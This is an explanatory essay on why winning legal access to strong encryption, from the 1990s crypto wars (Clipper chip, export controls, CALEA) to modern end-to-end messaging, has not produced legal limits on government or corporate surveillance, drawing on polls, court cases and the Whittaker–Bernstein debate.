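# Why technical privacy wins did not secure public support for limits on surveillance

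## What counts as a technical win, a legal limit and public support

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For a long time, strong encryption was used mainly by armies, spies and banks. When ordinary computer users began to want it in the 1990s, the United States government tried and failed to steer them towards a version whose keys the state could obtain (key escrow). The arguments since then over whether the public may use encryption that governments cannot read are known as the crypto wars, and the public has mostly won on the narrow question of who has the tools. WhatsApp, which encrypts personal messages by default, has about three billion users, according to *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, a 2026 Cryptography Engineering post by a specialist in such systems. In December 2024 the same government's cybersecurity agency,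 CISA, advised people with sensitive communications to "Use only end-to-end encrypted communications" (CISA, 2024).

In YouGov's 2026 opinion survey *Privacy and Government Surveillance*, 57% of American respondents thought that government surveillance had increased a lot in 25 years, and another 19% thought it had increased a little.

Surveillance can increase even as encryption improves. Encryption hides what people write, but governments have many other ways to learn about them. Laws could restrict those methods, though legal limits on surveillance have been rare, late and partial. It is hard to tell whether this is because the public does not want them, partly because people use "public support" to mean several different things.

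### How encryption works

*A Deep Dive on End-to-End Encryption*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, uses the example of Julia, who wants to pass a note to her friend César across a classroom. She shifts each letter three places down the alphabet, so that A becomes D, and César, who knows the number, shifts them back. Cryptographers call this method symmetric because the same key, here the number three, encrypts and decrypts the message. Any classmate can break the cipher by trying all 25 shifts. Computers prevent this by using keys so long that nobody can try every possibility, but Julia still has to get the key to César, and anyone who overhears it can read everything.

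Public-key cryptography avoids this problem. César's phone makes two linked keys, a public one that he can give to anyone and a private one that he keeps. People encrypt messages to him with the public key, and only the private key decrypts them. One well-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but working back from the product is hard. For example, César could pick the primes 2 and 11, which are far too small for real use. He publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3. To send him the message "5", Julia raises 5 to the power 3, which gives 125, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 15. César uses the primes to find his private key, 7, which works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 10. He raises 15 to the power 7, divides by 22 and gets a remainder of 5, which is Julia's message. An eavesdropper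 who splits 22 into 2 and 11 can also work out the 7, but RSA now usually uses primes of about three hundred digits, and nobody is known to have split the product of two primes that large. Signal and WhatsApp use different mathematics for the same purpose. Because public-key cryptography is slow, most systems use it only to agree on a symmetric key, which they then use to encrypt most of the data.

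How well public key encryption protects messages from a government depends on who holds the private key. EFF's *Public key encryption* notes that the same technique protects connections to websites. There the site holds the key, so messages are protected in transit, but the company can read them on its server. That suits a bank's customers, but it means that a mail or chat company can read its users' messages and a court can order it to hand them over. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices hold the keys, so the company's server stores and forwards text that the company cannot read.

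Police forces mostly dislike end-to-end encryption. *The Crypto Wars Are Over*, a 2021 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that they prefer what it calls "recoverable" encryption, which lets a third party produce the readable text if a court agrees. In 2019 the US attorney general, William Barr, and officials of other governments urged Facebook not to extend end-to-end encryption without a built-in way to get this kind of access. Any such built-in access is generally called exceptional access, though critics call it a backdoor.

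The user still has to trust somebody. An eavesdropper who tricks Julia into using the wrong public key can read her notes and pass them on, which is why messaging apps let two people compare security codes. WhatsApp's source code is also closed to outsiders, and Texas sued its owner, Meta, in May 2026, alleging that the encryption was not what the company claimed, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). *Cryptography Engineering*, discussing an earlier lawsuit with similar claims, could not rule out a secret copy of every message but thought Meta would get caught, since the evidence would be in an app that anyone can download and take apart.

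### What a phone company still sees

Metadata is data about who contacted whom, when, where and for how long, as opposed to the content of the communication. Scrambling a message does not hide its metadata. The classmates who pass Julia's note along cannot read it, but they know that she wrote to César, and when.

When AT&T (2024) disclosed that someone had illegally downloaded its call and text records, it also revealed what a phone company keeps. The records covered nearly all its cellular customers from May to October 2022. They did not include conversations, names or the times of calls, but they listed the numbers each phone had been in touch with and, for some records, the cell site involved, which gives a rough location. AT&T acknowledged that online tools can often match a number to a name. Stanford University's *AT&T Security Breach*, a notice to staff and students, added that the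 theft did not include WhatsApp information. However, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can see who its users are talking to even where it cannot see what they write.

Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) describes an experiment in which more than 800 volunteers let an app copy their phone logs, which held some 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a drugstore and the hotline for a heart-monitoring device, and the researchers concluded that this person probably had an irregular heartbeat. They inferred from calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line that another owned a semi-automatic rifle. These inferences cover a small selection of people and don't show how often the method worked across the whole group. Under the rules then in force, analysts at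 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, could examine anyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning the people the suspect had called and the people those people had called. The researchers estimated that this reached roughly 25,000 people from one phone. At the time, government agencies could get this kind of record without a warrant, on the theory that it was not very sensitive.

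### Warrants and mass surveillance

A warrant is a judge's or magistrate's permission to search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and sets conditions for warrants (full text in Bomboy 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). Officers must show probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime, to a magistrate who has no stake in the case. The warrant must also be specific, "particularly describing the place to be searched". Lawyers call this requirement particularity, and it is the hardest condition for mass surveillance to meet.

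Targeted surveillance starts with a suspect and collects data about that person, while mass surveillance starts with everybody's data and searches it for suspects. The facts of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) show the difference and how the two can blur. In 2019 police in Midlothian, Virginia, were investigating a credit union robbery and had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building in the half hour before and after the robbery. The circle covered about 70,000 square metres, including homes and a church. According to EFF (2026), Google had to search the accounts of hundreds of millions of users to find those phones. Further steps cut the list to three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

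The search covered everyone's data and produced three names, under a warrant that a magistrate had signed. The trial court thought that police would have needed probable cause for each person inside the circle. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, and left a lower court to decide whether this sort of warrant can be specific enough. A warrant therefore does not by itself show that surveillance was targeted.

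### Technical wins and legal limits

A technical win is a change in tools, or in the rules on tools, that makes some surveillance harder regardless of surveillance law. A legal limit is a statute, court ruling or other binding rule that restricts what a government may collect, search, buy or infer about people.

Technical wins and legal limits can happen separately. In April 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for everybody in an ordinary update. Fortune (2016) observed that a billion people got it without having to consider the arguments about privacy and national security. No legislature had voted and no agency had lost a legal power. Two years later, in *Carpenter v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's location history from the network's cell-site records, so they generally need a warrant. The ruling made phones no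 harder to track technically, and phone companies kept collecting the records.

Google's location records gained both technical and legal protection. Since July 2025 Google has stored them on users' own devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. The *Chatrie* ruling followed in June 2026. Google's change works even against a valid warrant but protects only Google's records, while the ruling also covers data held by other companies but lets police get it with a valid warrant. EFF warns that police can still get location data in bulk from data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, or ask a phone network for everyone who was near a particular tower.

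Companies and legislators can also undo a technical win. Meta announced that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026, despite protests from the Global Encryption Coalition (2026). In December 2026, EFF's Mullin (2026) warned in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that a "must-pass" defence bill could include the STOP CSAM Act, which EFF regards as a threat to anyone who uses encrypted messaging.

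### Three meanings of public support

Stated support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour a limit. Salience is how much the issue matters to them when they vote, donate or contact politicians. Support in a legislature is the ability to change votes there, which depends on much besides public opinion, including who controls the timetable and which members are wavering.

A representative can lose votes by backing a limit on surveillance that most voters favour. Suppose that in a district of 1,000 voters, 600 favour a limit, 200 oppose it and the rest have no view. Ten of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, as would 40 of the opponents, perhaps because they worry about crime. A representative who backs the limit would then end up with 30 fewer votes than one who opposes it, even if polls accurately show majority support, because the majority cares less about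 the issue.

In one dispute of the crypto wars, the outcome did not match stated public support. In early 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would let investigators into the locked iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. *Reframing the Crypto Wars* (Waldron and Lesmes, 2021) cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 51% thought Apple should help, 38% thought it should not and 11% were unsure. The paper describes opinion as nearly equally split, although the gap was 13 points. Apple never wrote the software. The FBI paid someone else to open the phone, and the dispute ended without a ruling. In France that same year, a bill to mandate backdoors failed by a single vote.

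In 2016, public support for encryption failed in the American poll. It held narrowly in the French parliament, though one vote reveals little about what French voters wanted. How much people cared about the issue may explain some of the American result. The CSIS commentary criticizes a "vocal minority" that opposes any compromise, and describes Congress as unlikely to restrict encryption anyway. Limits on surveillance tend to show the opposite pattern, since many polls find majority support for them but few statutes impose them. Support for these limits has therefore not failed in polls, though it may well have failed as pressure on politicians.

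### How to read a surveillance poll

In June 2013, just after the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records, three polling organisations asked about the programme. iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* compares the results. Pew and the *Washington Post* found a 15-point margin in favour, Gallup a 16-point margin against, and CBS News a 20-point margin against.

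Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013) tested how the wording of a question affects support for surveillance. Pew asked 2,002 adults whether they would favour a government data-collection programme, and randomly varied whether the description specified metadata or content, whether it specified phone calls or emails, and whether it mentioned court approval or terrorism. Adding "with court approval" raised support by 12 points, and adding "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" raised it by 9. Swapping phone calls for emails made almost no difference. Support ranged from 16%, for collecting content with no mention of courts or terrorism, to 41%, for collecting metadata with both mentioned. Each of those two figures is based on only about 250 people, but the 25-point gap is about three times what chance would readily produce in groups that small.

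More people opposed the programme than favoured it in every version of Pew Research Center's experiment. Yet a separate Pew survey at about the same time found that 50% approved of the government's actual data collection and 44% disapproved. Pew's explanation is that people judge what the government already does more kindly than what it might do. That is plausible, but the two questions also described the collection differently. In the experiment, Pew described collection from "nearly all" calls or emails in the US, while the other question, as Agiesta (2013) noted for the Associated Press, did not specify that the communications were in the US. Agiesta also found that very few pollsters had repeated their own basic question word for word in the two months after the disclosures, which makes any trend over that summer hard to trust.

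It also matters who paid for a poll, because a sponsor can use wording to get the number it wants without lying. An intelligence agency could truthfully mention that the NSA's phone-records programme had court approval and was part of the fight against terrorism, and a campaign group could leave out both facts without saying anything false. Sponsors also choose what to publish, so a full questionnaire is more informative than a press release.

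Survey questions that name a trade-off with security need careful interpretation. YouGov has asked Americans whether they would sacrifice more personal privacy "if it resulted in less crime and terrorism". YouGov (2025) found 42% willing, up from 35% in March 2017. Critics of surveillance dispute the question's premise that giving up privacy would make people safer. The answers measure how people would choose if that premise were true, not whether they believe it.

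The "not sure" share depends heavily on whether the pollster offers it as an answer. Pew's interviewers in 2013 recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it. YouGov lists "not sure" on the screen, and when it asked again in June 2026 about trading away privacy, 34% would give it up, 38% would not and 28% were not sure. Excluding the unsure turns the 38% into a 53% majority against giving up privacy.

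## How strong encryption became legal, 1991–2000

At the start of the 1990s, no law stopped people from encrypting messages inside the United States, but companies needed a licence to export strong encryption products. Few ordinary people used such products, though officials at the FBI and the NSA expected that to change as personal computers and email spread.

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a passage to a draft anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should make sure the government could obtain the "plaintext", or readable content, of messages when the law authorised it. The passage was a "sense of Congress", a non-binding statement of opinion, and it never became law. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), who describe the episode in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, think companies still took the hint.

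The programmer Philip Zimmermann also noticed the Senate language. He was already working on Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let people encrypt email and files with keys only they held. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the language led him to work faster, and he gave PGP away in 1991. It soon spread abroad, although exporting it without a licence was a federal crime. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it three years later without giving a reason.

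PGP showed that one programmer could put strong encryption beyond the government's reach, but few people used it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, and Mitch Kapor, who co-founded EFF, agreed that it was too difficult for most people. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's top lawyer, recalled that the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. The NSA worried more about big companies, and in 1992 AT&T announced a cheap device that would encrypt phone calls.

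### How the Clipper chip worked

On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, a microchip called Clipper that would encrypt phone calls strongly while letting the government decrypt them. It used Skipjack, a secret NSA algorithm with 80-bit keys. (A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1.)

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent device key. The government split the device key between two escrow agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011, one agency gets four random bits, say 0110. The other gets 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random bits differ. Comparing the two strings in the same way restores 1011, but either string alone reveals nothing about the key. Giving each agency half of an 80-bit key would have been much weaker, because each would have had only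 40 bits left to guess.

When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary session key and used it to scramble the conversation. The caller's chip also sent a "law enforcement access field", which contained the chip's serial number, the session key encrypted with the device key, and a checksum, a short number the receiving chip used to check that the field was genuine. The chip encrypted the whole field with a key common to all Clipper chips before sending it.

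Police with a wiretap order would record the call, open the field with the common key and read the serial number. They would use that number to get the two parts of the device key from the two agencies, combine them, recover the session key and listen. The device key would also open every other call the phone had encrypted, so the scheme depended on officials using it only for the calls the order covered.

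The administration called Clipper voluntary and planned to buy enough Clipper devices to make it the market standard. Two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. Apple, IBM and other companies objected, as did civil liberties groups and the Cypherpunks, a loose network of programmers who saw encryption as a defence against the state. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to.

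Officials had seen this problem themselves. In *Prepared Statement of Marc Rotenberg*, Rotenberg (1997) told a House subcommittee about documents that his privacy group, EPIC, had obtained from the FBI. According to these, the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department advised the White House in February 1993, two months before the announcement, that such schemes would work only if every encryption product included them, which would take legislation. The scheme announced to the public was nevertheless voluntary.

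### Blaze's 65,536 guesses

The government adopted Clipper's technology as a federal standard in February 1994. By June, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had found a way to use the chip's encryption while preventing the government from decrypting the messages.

The receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the access field had a valid checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a field of random bits had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A caller could test random fields on a chip until one worked, which would take about 44 minutes on average at 25 attempts a second. The fake field would contain nonsense instead of the session key, so the escrow agencies' keys would be useless to a wiretapper.

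The caller had to repeat the search for each new session key, which made the trick awkward for phone calls but tolerable for stored files or email. A longer, 32-bit checksum would have fixed the flaw, because the same search would have taken more than five years.

A better chip would not have answered Leahy's objection, because two people could encrypt a message with PGP before sending it through Clipper. Police who decrypted the Clipper layer would then find only more encrypted text. Blaze's finding did more damage to the government's credibility, since the NSA had designed the system and a single outside researcher had found a way around it.

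### What Americans told pollsters

In early 1994, Yankelovich Partners polled 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN. Two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving the police's ability to wiretap, and 80% opposed the Clipper Chip when told about it (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994, *Who Should Keep the Keys?*).

Kehl and colleagues report the 80% without the words "when informed", which makes it sound like an opinion Americans already held. Many respondents had probably never heard of Clipper and were reacting to the interviewer's description. Elmer-DeWitt's article does not include that description, which could have mentioned court orders or drug traffickers, or simply a government key to every phone. In Pew's 2013 experiment, mentioning court approval shifted answers by 12 points. Even a shift that large would have left about two-thirds against Clipper, so the poll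 is decent evidence that a majority opposed it, but not that the public was following the issue.

Other polls from the 1990s were less favourable to the campaigners. In an October 1997 Georgia Tech survey of web users, 40% favoured key escrow, 26% opposed it and 20% had no opinion (GVU's WWW Surveying Team, 1997, *Privacy Bulleted List*). Among self-rated experts, 43% opposed it. In the same survey, 89% agreed that they should be able to communicate online without others reading the content. Many respondents evidently wanted private messages but accepted that the state could hold a spare key, perhaps because they took "others" to mean hackers and employers.

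These web users were not a random sample. Pitkow and Kehoe (1997), in *Consumer Privacy 1997*, explained that the surveys recruited people through popular websites, and argued that the large number of responses made up for this. A large sample does not correct for who chooses to answer, but any tilt towards technical enthusiasts would probably have increased opposition to escrow, so the 40% is hard to attribute to recruitment.

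In a 1996 survey for the credit-reporting company Equifax, the pollster Louis Harris asked about government scanning of internet messages. Bear's summary, *Internet Users Value Their Privacy*, reports that 49% of internet users wanted to restrict it, compared with 34% of non-users. A more detailed table in a House hearing record has the same totals, probably from the same question, and shows 64% of non-users agreeing with the opposite position, 35% of them strongly. Most Americans were not yet online, so the people with the least reason to care about encryption made up most of the electorate. More internet users objected to commercial tracking. EPIC (1996) reported from the same survey that 71% opposed letting online services track them for marketing.

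The polls are also weak evidence of how much people cared about the issue. By March 1994 a petition against Clipper had 45,000 signatures, a large number for the early internet but roughly one for every 4,000 American adults.

### The wiretap law that passed

In October 1994, with Clipper failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The FBI had complained that it was losing the ability to tap calls as phone companies moved to digital equipment. CALEA required the companies to build their networks so that officers with legal authority could still intercept calls.

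Privacy groups bargained hard over the bill. It requires a phone company to decrypt a customer's messages only if the company supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so a company could offer encryption without keeping a key. Kehl and colleagues count this as an important win for the pro-encryption side, and it did stop CALEA from becoming a ban on strong encryption. But it helped only people who encrypted their calls, and in 1994 almost nobody did. Everyone else made unencrypted calls on networks that the law required to be ready for wiretaps.

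Earlier that year two-thirds of the Time/CNN sample had preferred keeping calls private to letting police tap them. The poll offered a starker choice than CALEA, which preserved wiretaps that courts could already authorise and did not expand the grounds for them. Still, that majority did not stop the bill. Phone companies sold mainly to Americans, so they could not argue, as software companies did against Clipper, that foreigners would refuse to buy the product.

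### Export controls and the length of a key

Until 1996 the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could generally export products with keys of up to 40 bits, but the State Department refused most applications for anything longer. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about exporting Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, officials said the printed book could be exported freely but a floppy disk with the same source code could not.

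Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys that an attacker may have to try in a "brute force" search. In early 1997 a Berkeley student used 250 workstations to crack a 40-bit message in about three and a half hours. *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell* (1997) puts the machines' combined speed at 100 billion keys an hour. The times below are for searching half the possible keys at that speed, because on average an attacker finds the key halfway through. The last column assumes computers a million times faster.

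| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at the student's speed | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5.5 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 41 years | 22 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.9 × 10²³ years | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ years |

Trying every possible key takes 65,536 times as much work at 56 bits as at 40, but a determined government could still hope to break a message encrypted with a 56-bit key. At 128 bits, the length PGP used, the search would take many times the present age of the universe, and no plausible improvement in computers would make it practical.

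Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, used these figures to argue that police could not rely on brute force and needed access to keys. Litt (1997) made the same case for the Justice Department in *Prepared Statement of Robert S. Litt*, and estimated that a $30 million supercomputer would need a year and 87 days to find one 56-bit key. In July 1998 EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. Campaigners drew the opposite conclusion from the Berkeley result. In *Prepared Statement of Jerry Berman*, Berman (1997) told the same House subcommittee that 40-bit keys were insecure and 56-bit keys inadequate, and cited a panel of cryptographers who recommended at least 90 bits.

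The export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States. A company could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but many companies found it too expensive to make both and sold only the weak one.

From 1994 the administration tried to trade export permission for key escrow. Its later proposals had private agents hold the keys and called the system "key recovery", partly on the theory that businesses would want a spare key if an employee lost one. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future ones. EPIC found that under the draft regulations, permission would last only six months at a time and renewal would depend on progress on key recovery. The draft defined recovery as access to plaintext "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user",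 which EPIC considered an exact description of Clipper.

Members of Congress pushed back with the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have protected the right to use and sell encryption and relaxed the export rules. It eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority, but never became law. The administration instead eased the export rules through regulation. In September 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit exports, and a year later it announced that it would lift nearly all limits on retail products of any key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000. They kept controls on exports to sanctioned countries and some on exports to foreign governments, but freed most commercial software and publicly available source code.

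Browsers, banks and online shops could now use full-strength encryption worldwide. Critics later charged that the commerce this made possible contributed to a new kind of surveillance by companies. The technical win in encryption did not bring legal limits on surveillance. Congress had not written a right to encrypt into law, and police still had the wiretap powers they had held in 1991, now supported by CALEA.

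### What ended key escrow

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's finding the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. This description is reasonable for the chip itself, which an industry analyst pronounced dead in January 1995, but it does not explain why the administration pursued other versions of escrow for about three more years.

In early 2021, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people who had been involved, including former officials, company representatives and campaigners, to find out why the whole policy ended. They concluded that industry's argument about lost sales was decisive. Companies had said that foreign customers would not buy products if the US government could get the keys, and would turn to foreign suppliers instead. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired President Clinton's interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Denning,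 who had publicly defended Clipper, agreed that industry had perhaps played the largest part.

In 1997 the American delegate to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, asked its members whether they would endorse key escrow. Rotenberg, who attended the meetings, reported that only one did. The European Commission rejected the idea that October. Without foreign governments' support, American companies could not promise customers that every supplier would face the same rules, and the administration dropped the policy soon afterwards.

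Only about a fifth of the 55 people Jarvis and Martin approached gave interviews, more than 20 years after the events. Some had reason to exaggerate their own side's influence, among them Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA and thought that his allies' lobbying had made the difference. Baker complained that "nobody looked too closely" at the lost-sales argument, and the evidence for it was mixed. An industry count in 1993 found 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones, but Litt pointed out that many of the foreign products varied in quality and were not widely used. Still, several officials remembered the argument as persuasive, so it could have changed policy even if it was wrong.

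Industry was not united in principle either. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to develop key recovery in October 1996, just as Gore offered them export concessions, and more than 50 eventually joined. Within a year, Bidzos was attacking key recovery in the *New York Times*. Denning thinks the companies wanted export relief, and their behaviour supports her view.

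The courts deserve more credit for the end of export controls than for the end of escrow. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption tool. Hash functions, which make a fixed-length fingerprint of a file, were legal to export, but encryption tools were not. With EFF's backing, he sued in 1995 for the right to publish the program. In *Bernstein v. United States*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking. A court in Washington had dismissed Karn's similar claim in March 1996.

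Patel also struck down the rules that replaced the munitions controls, but her order was on hold pending appeal when the administration abandoned escrow. McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to senior officials and the President never treated the cases as important, but Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the rulings the "main driver" and said he had not seen industry as a big influence.

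By 1999 the legal threat was more serious. That May a federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein, and in September the White House announced its export reversal. Two weeks later the full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the new rules came before it could do so. The government may have wanted to avoid a binding defeat, and its decision to free public source code from export controls fits that explanation. Jarvis and Martin cite no document or interview that settles the question, because their account of the case stops in 1997.

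George also thought the administration gave up because the country was "up in arms" about privacy, but the polls don't support so strong a claim. Jim Dempsey, a campaigner who had earlier worked for a House committee, remembered that a large group in the middle of Congress was not much engaged either way. Baker doubted that privacy groups and academics could have won alone, but considered them formidable when allied with Silicon Valley. Their contribution was partly technical. *The risks of key recovery, key escrow, and trusted third-party encryption* (1997), by Blaze, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and other cryptographers, warned that such systems would be costly and insecure, which made it harder for officials to ask for trust.

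Privacy also mattered commercially. American companies feared losing foreign buyers who did not want Washington to read their messages, and they could present that preference to Congress as billions of dollars in lost sales. Americans who felt the same way about their own calls had no comparable lobby when CALEA passed.

The government's position was also weak because domestic encryption was already legal. Escrow therefore required either a law to make it compulsory or companies willing to adopt it. Congress was deadlocked, with bills on both sides failing, and companies would not cooperate unless they could sell the product abroad. Inaction favoured encryption, but it hindered people who wanted new limits on wiretapping or data collection, because they needed Congress to act.

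## Whether the encryption victory opened the way to commercial surveillance

In 2005 the hackers Rop Gonggrijp and Frank Rieger gave a talk called "We lost the war" at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. Companies had been free to export strong encryption for more than five years, but the speakers thought that surveillance and centralised control of networks had advanced since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Meredith Whittaker (2024), president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, calls the talk prescient and argues that the encryption campaigners' victory in 1999 helped to create the surveillance that followed.

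### Whittaker's argument

Whittaker starts with the needs of online commerce. Customers had to be able to send a card number without a thief reading it and to check that the shop was genuine, and public-key cryptography made both possible. The OECD projected a $1 trillion market by 2005, and the Clinton administration wanted American companies to dominate that market worldwide, so it had a strong reason to give way on encryption.

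During the same years, the administration was deciding how companies could treat their customers' data. Its 1997 policy paper on electronic commerce endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and, in Whittaker's account, put no restrictions on surveillance by private companies. She thinks the policy encouraged tracking as well as permitting it, because advertisers believe they can influence people better if they know more about them.

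Companies then used encryption mostly where it made them money. They quickly adopted SSL, a protocol that encrypts the link between a browser and a website, because it protected payments. The big email providers did not build PGP into their services, which would have stopped them from reading their customers' messages.

The government could ask companies for the data they had collected. Classification and corporate secrecy kept this cooperation out of public view, so neither side had to argue publicly about backdoors again. Whittaker suspects that officials gave up on controlling encryption because they had realised this, but admits that she has "no hard proof".

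She concludes that "the legacy of the crypto wars was to trade privacy for encryption". She still counts legal encryption as a win "in a narrow sense" and wants people to defend end-to-end encryption. She criticizes the campaigners for treating encryption as the goal, and for fearing the government while trusting the market.

### The research she draws on

Whittaker relies partly on the sociologist Karina Rider. Rider's master's thesis, *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), reviewed 112 congressional hearings and statements on encryption from 1993 to 1999. The dominant argument in them was that looser controls would protect people from criminals when they bought and sold things. Lawmakers withdrew their proposals to regulate encryption and spent the next decade working quietly with companies. Rider concluded that people used the growth of consumer privacy to "justify" a loss of privacy from the police.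 In a 2017 article based on the thesis, she replaced "justify" with "achieve". Speeches in Congress are good evidence for "justify" but weak evidence for "achieve", because they record how people argued and not what the agencies did afterwards.

In a paper in Gehl, Karppi and colleagues' *If Not, Else* (2023), Sarah Myers West used the archives of the Computer History Museum to examine why encryption came to protect payments but not private messages. RSA designed its products for businesses and enforced its patents aggressively. Zimmermann designed PGP to protect its users' privacy, but complex code, RSA's patents and unclear legal status hampered it. Myers West suggests that the constant threat of regulation helped to marginalise private messaging. This is hard to reconcile with Whittaker's conclusion, because it puts some of the blame on the government's restrictions and none on their removal.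 PGP might have spread further if the campaigners had won sooner.

*Profit over Privacy* (Crain, 2021), a history of online advertising, traces commercial tracking to marketers, start-ups, investors and politicians who wanted to commercialise the web as fast as possible. Crain picks out two decisions, neither of them about encryption. From the late 1980s, federal policymakers handed the internet to private companies without rules on the data they could collect. At the end of the 1990s, when advocacy groups campaigned for such rules, Congress and the White House put the industry's growth first. In an interview with Tech Policy Press (*The Privacy Imperative*), Crain attributed the choice of legal framework to "elite policy makers" and the people they spoke to. Crain describes the result as an acceleration of older trends.

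### The 1997 commerce framework

Whittaker criticises Clinton and Gore's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1 July 1997), which set out the general rule that governments should avoid "undue restrictions" and encourage industry to regulate itself. Its privacy chapter endorsed voluntary principles under which companies should tell people what information they collect and why, and people should have a choice about it and some redress if misuse harms them. Clinton and Gore preferred private efforts to regulation but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if those efforts did not protect privacy effectively.

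Whittaker is right that none of this bound anyone. Officials also had plenty of warning. Participants in a Federal Trade Commission workshop in April 1995 called online privacy a pressing concern, according to the commission staff's *Challenges and Opportunities*, and most internet users in the 1996 Equifax survey opposed tracking for marketing. The administration left the matter to companies despite this stated support for limiting them.

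The chapter on security causes more trouble for Whittaker's argument. In it, Clinton and Gore were still promoting key recovery and planned to work with Congress on rules for releasing keys to the police. They published it more than two years before the White House announced that it would lift most export limits. The administration therefore chose not to regulate commercial tracking while it still hoped to keep access to encrypted messages, so the campaigners' later victory cannot have caused that decision. More probably, both resulted from the administration's wish to see online commerce grow. Whittaker says much the same when she describes the drive to commercialise the internet as the catalyst for the crypto wars.

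European governments treated encryption and personal data as separate questions. The European Union had already adopted a directive that barred companies from sending personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the European Commission also rejected key escrow. Clinton and Gore saw the directive as a possible obstacle to trade and wanted to persuade other countries to accept solutions developed by industry.

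### Bernstein's reply

Daniel Bernstein, who had sued for the right to publish Snuffle, replied to Whittaker on his blog, cr.yp.to, in October 2024. He asked how keeping the export controls would have reduced corporate surveillance.

Whittaker said that the growth of encrypted commerce and of corporate databases "would not have been possible" without strong encryption. Bernstein points out that online commerce was already booming under the export controls. Amazon's revenue rose from $15.75 million in 1996 to $147.79 million in 1997, $609.82 million in 1998 and $1.64 billion in 1999. He says 95% of SSL connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA, which uses primes of only about 77 digits, so customers evidently bought books over weak encryption.

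These figures stop in 1999, so they do not show that commerce could have grown for another 25 years on 512-bit keys, which faster computers would have made easy to break. Bernstein answers that online shopping has survived every other kind of security failure, including a virus that had destroyed data on a million computers by 1999. Both his answer and Whittaker's claim are guesses about a world that never existed. Bernstein's example of Facebook is harder to dismiss, because its business depends on surveillance. It had half a billion users by 2010, when connections to it were reportedly unencrypted.

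He also objects that Whittaker describes no mechanism. When a customer orders a book online, a longer key protects the order better against eavesdroppers, but the shop can read, keep, analyse or sell the order whatever the key length. Longer keys give the shop no new information about its customers. They could have increased tracking only indirectly, by making people more willing to shop and browse online, and Whittaker gives no evidence that many people had stayed away because the keys were short.

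Bernstein adds that corporate surveillance is much older than the crypto wars. He cites a 2007 study for the US National Academies, which found that credit agencies, banks, phone companies and marketing firms used computers to compile customer dossiers in unprecedented quantities, and that the dossiers had become a public controversy by the 1960s. Surveillance could therefore grow quickly without legal encryption, though legal encryption may still have added to its growth.

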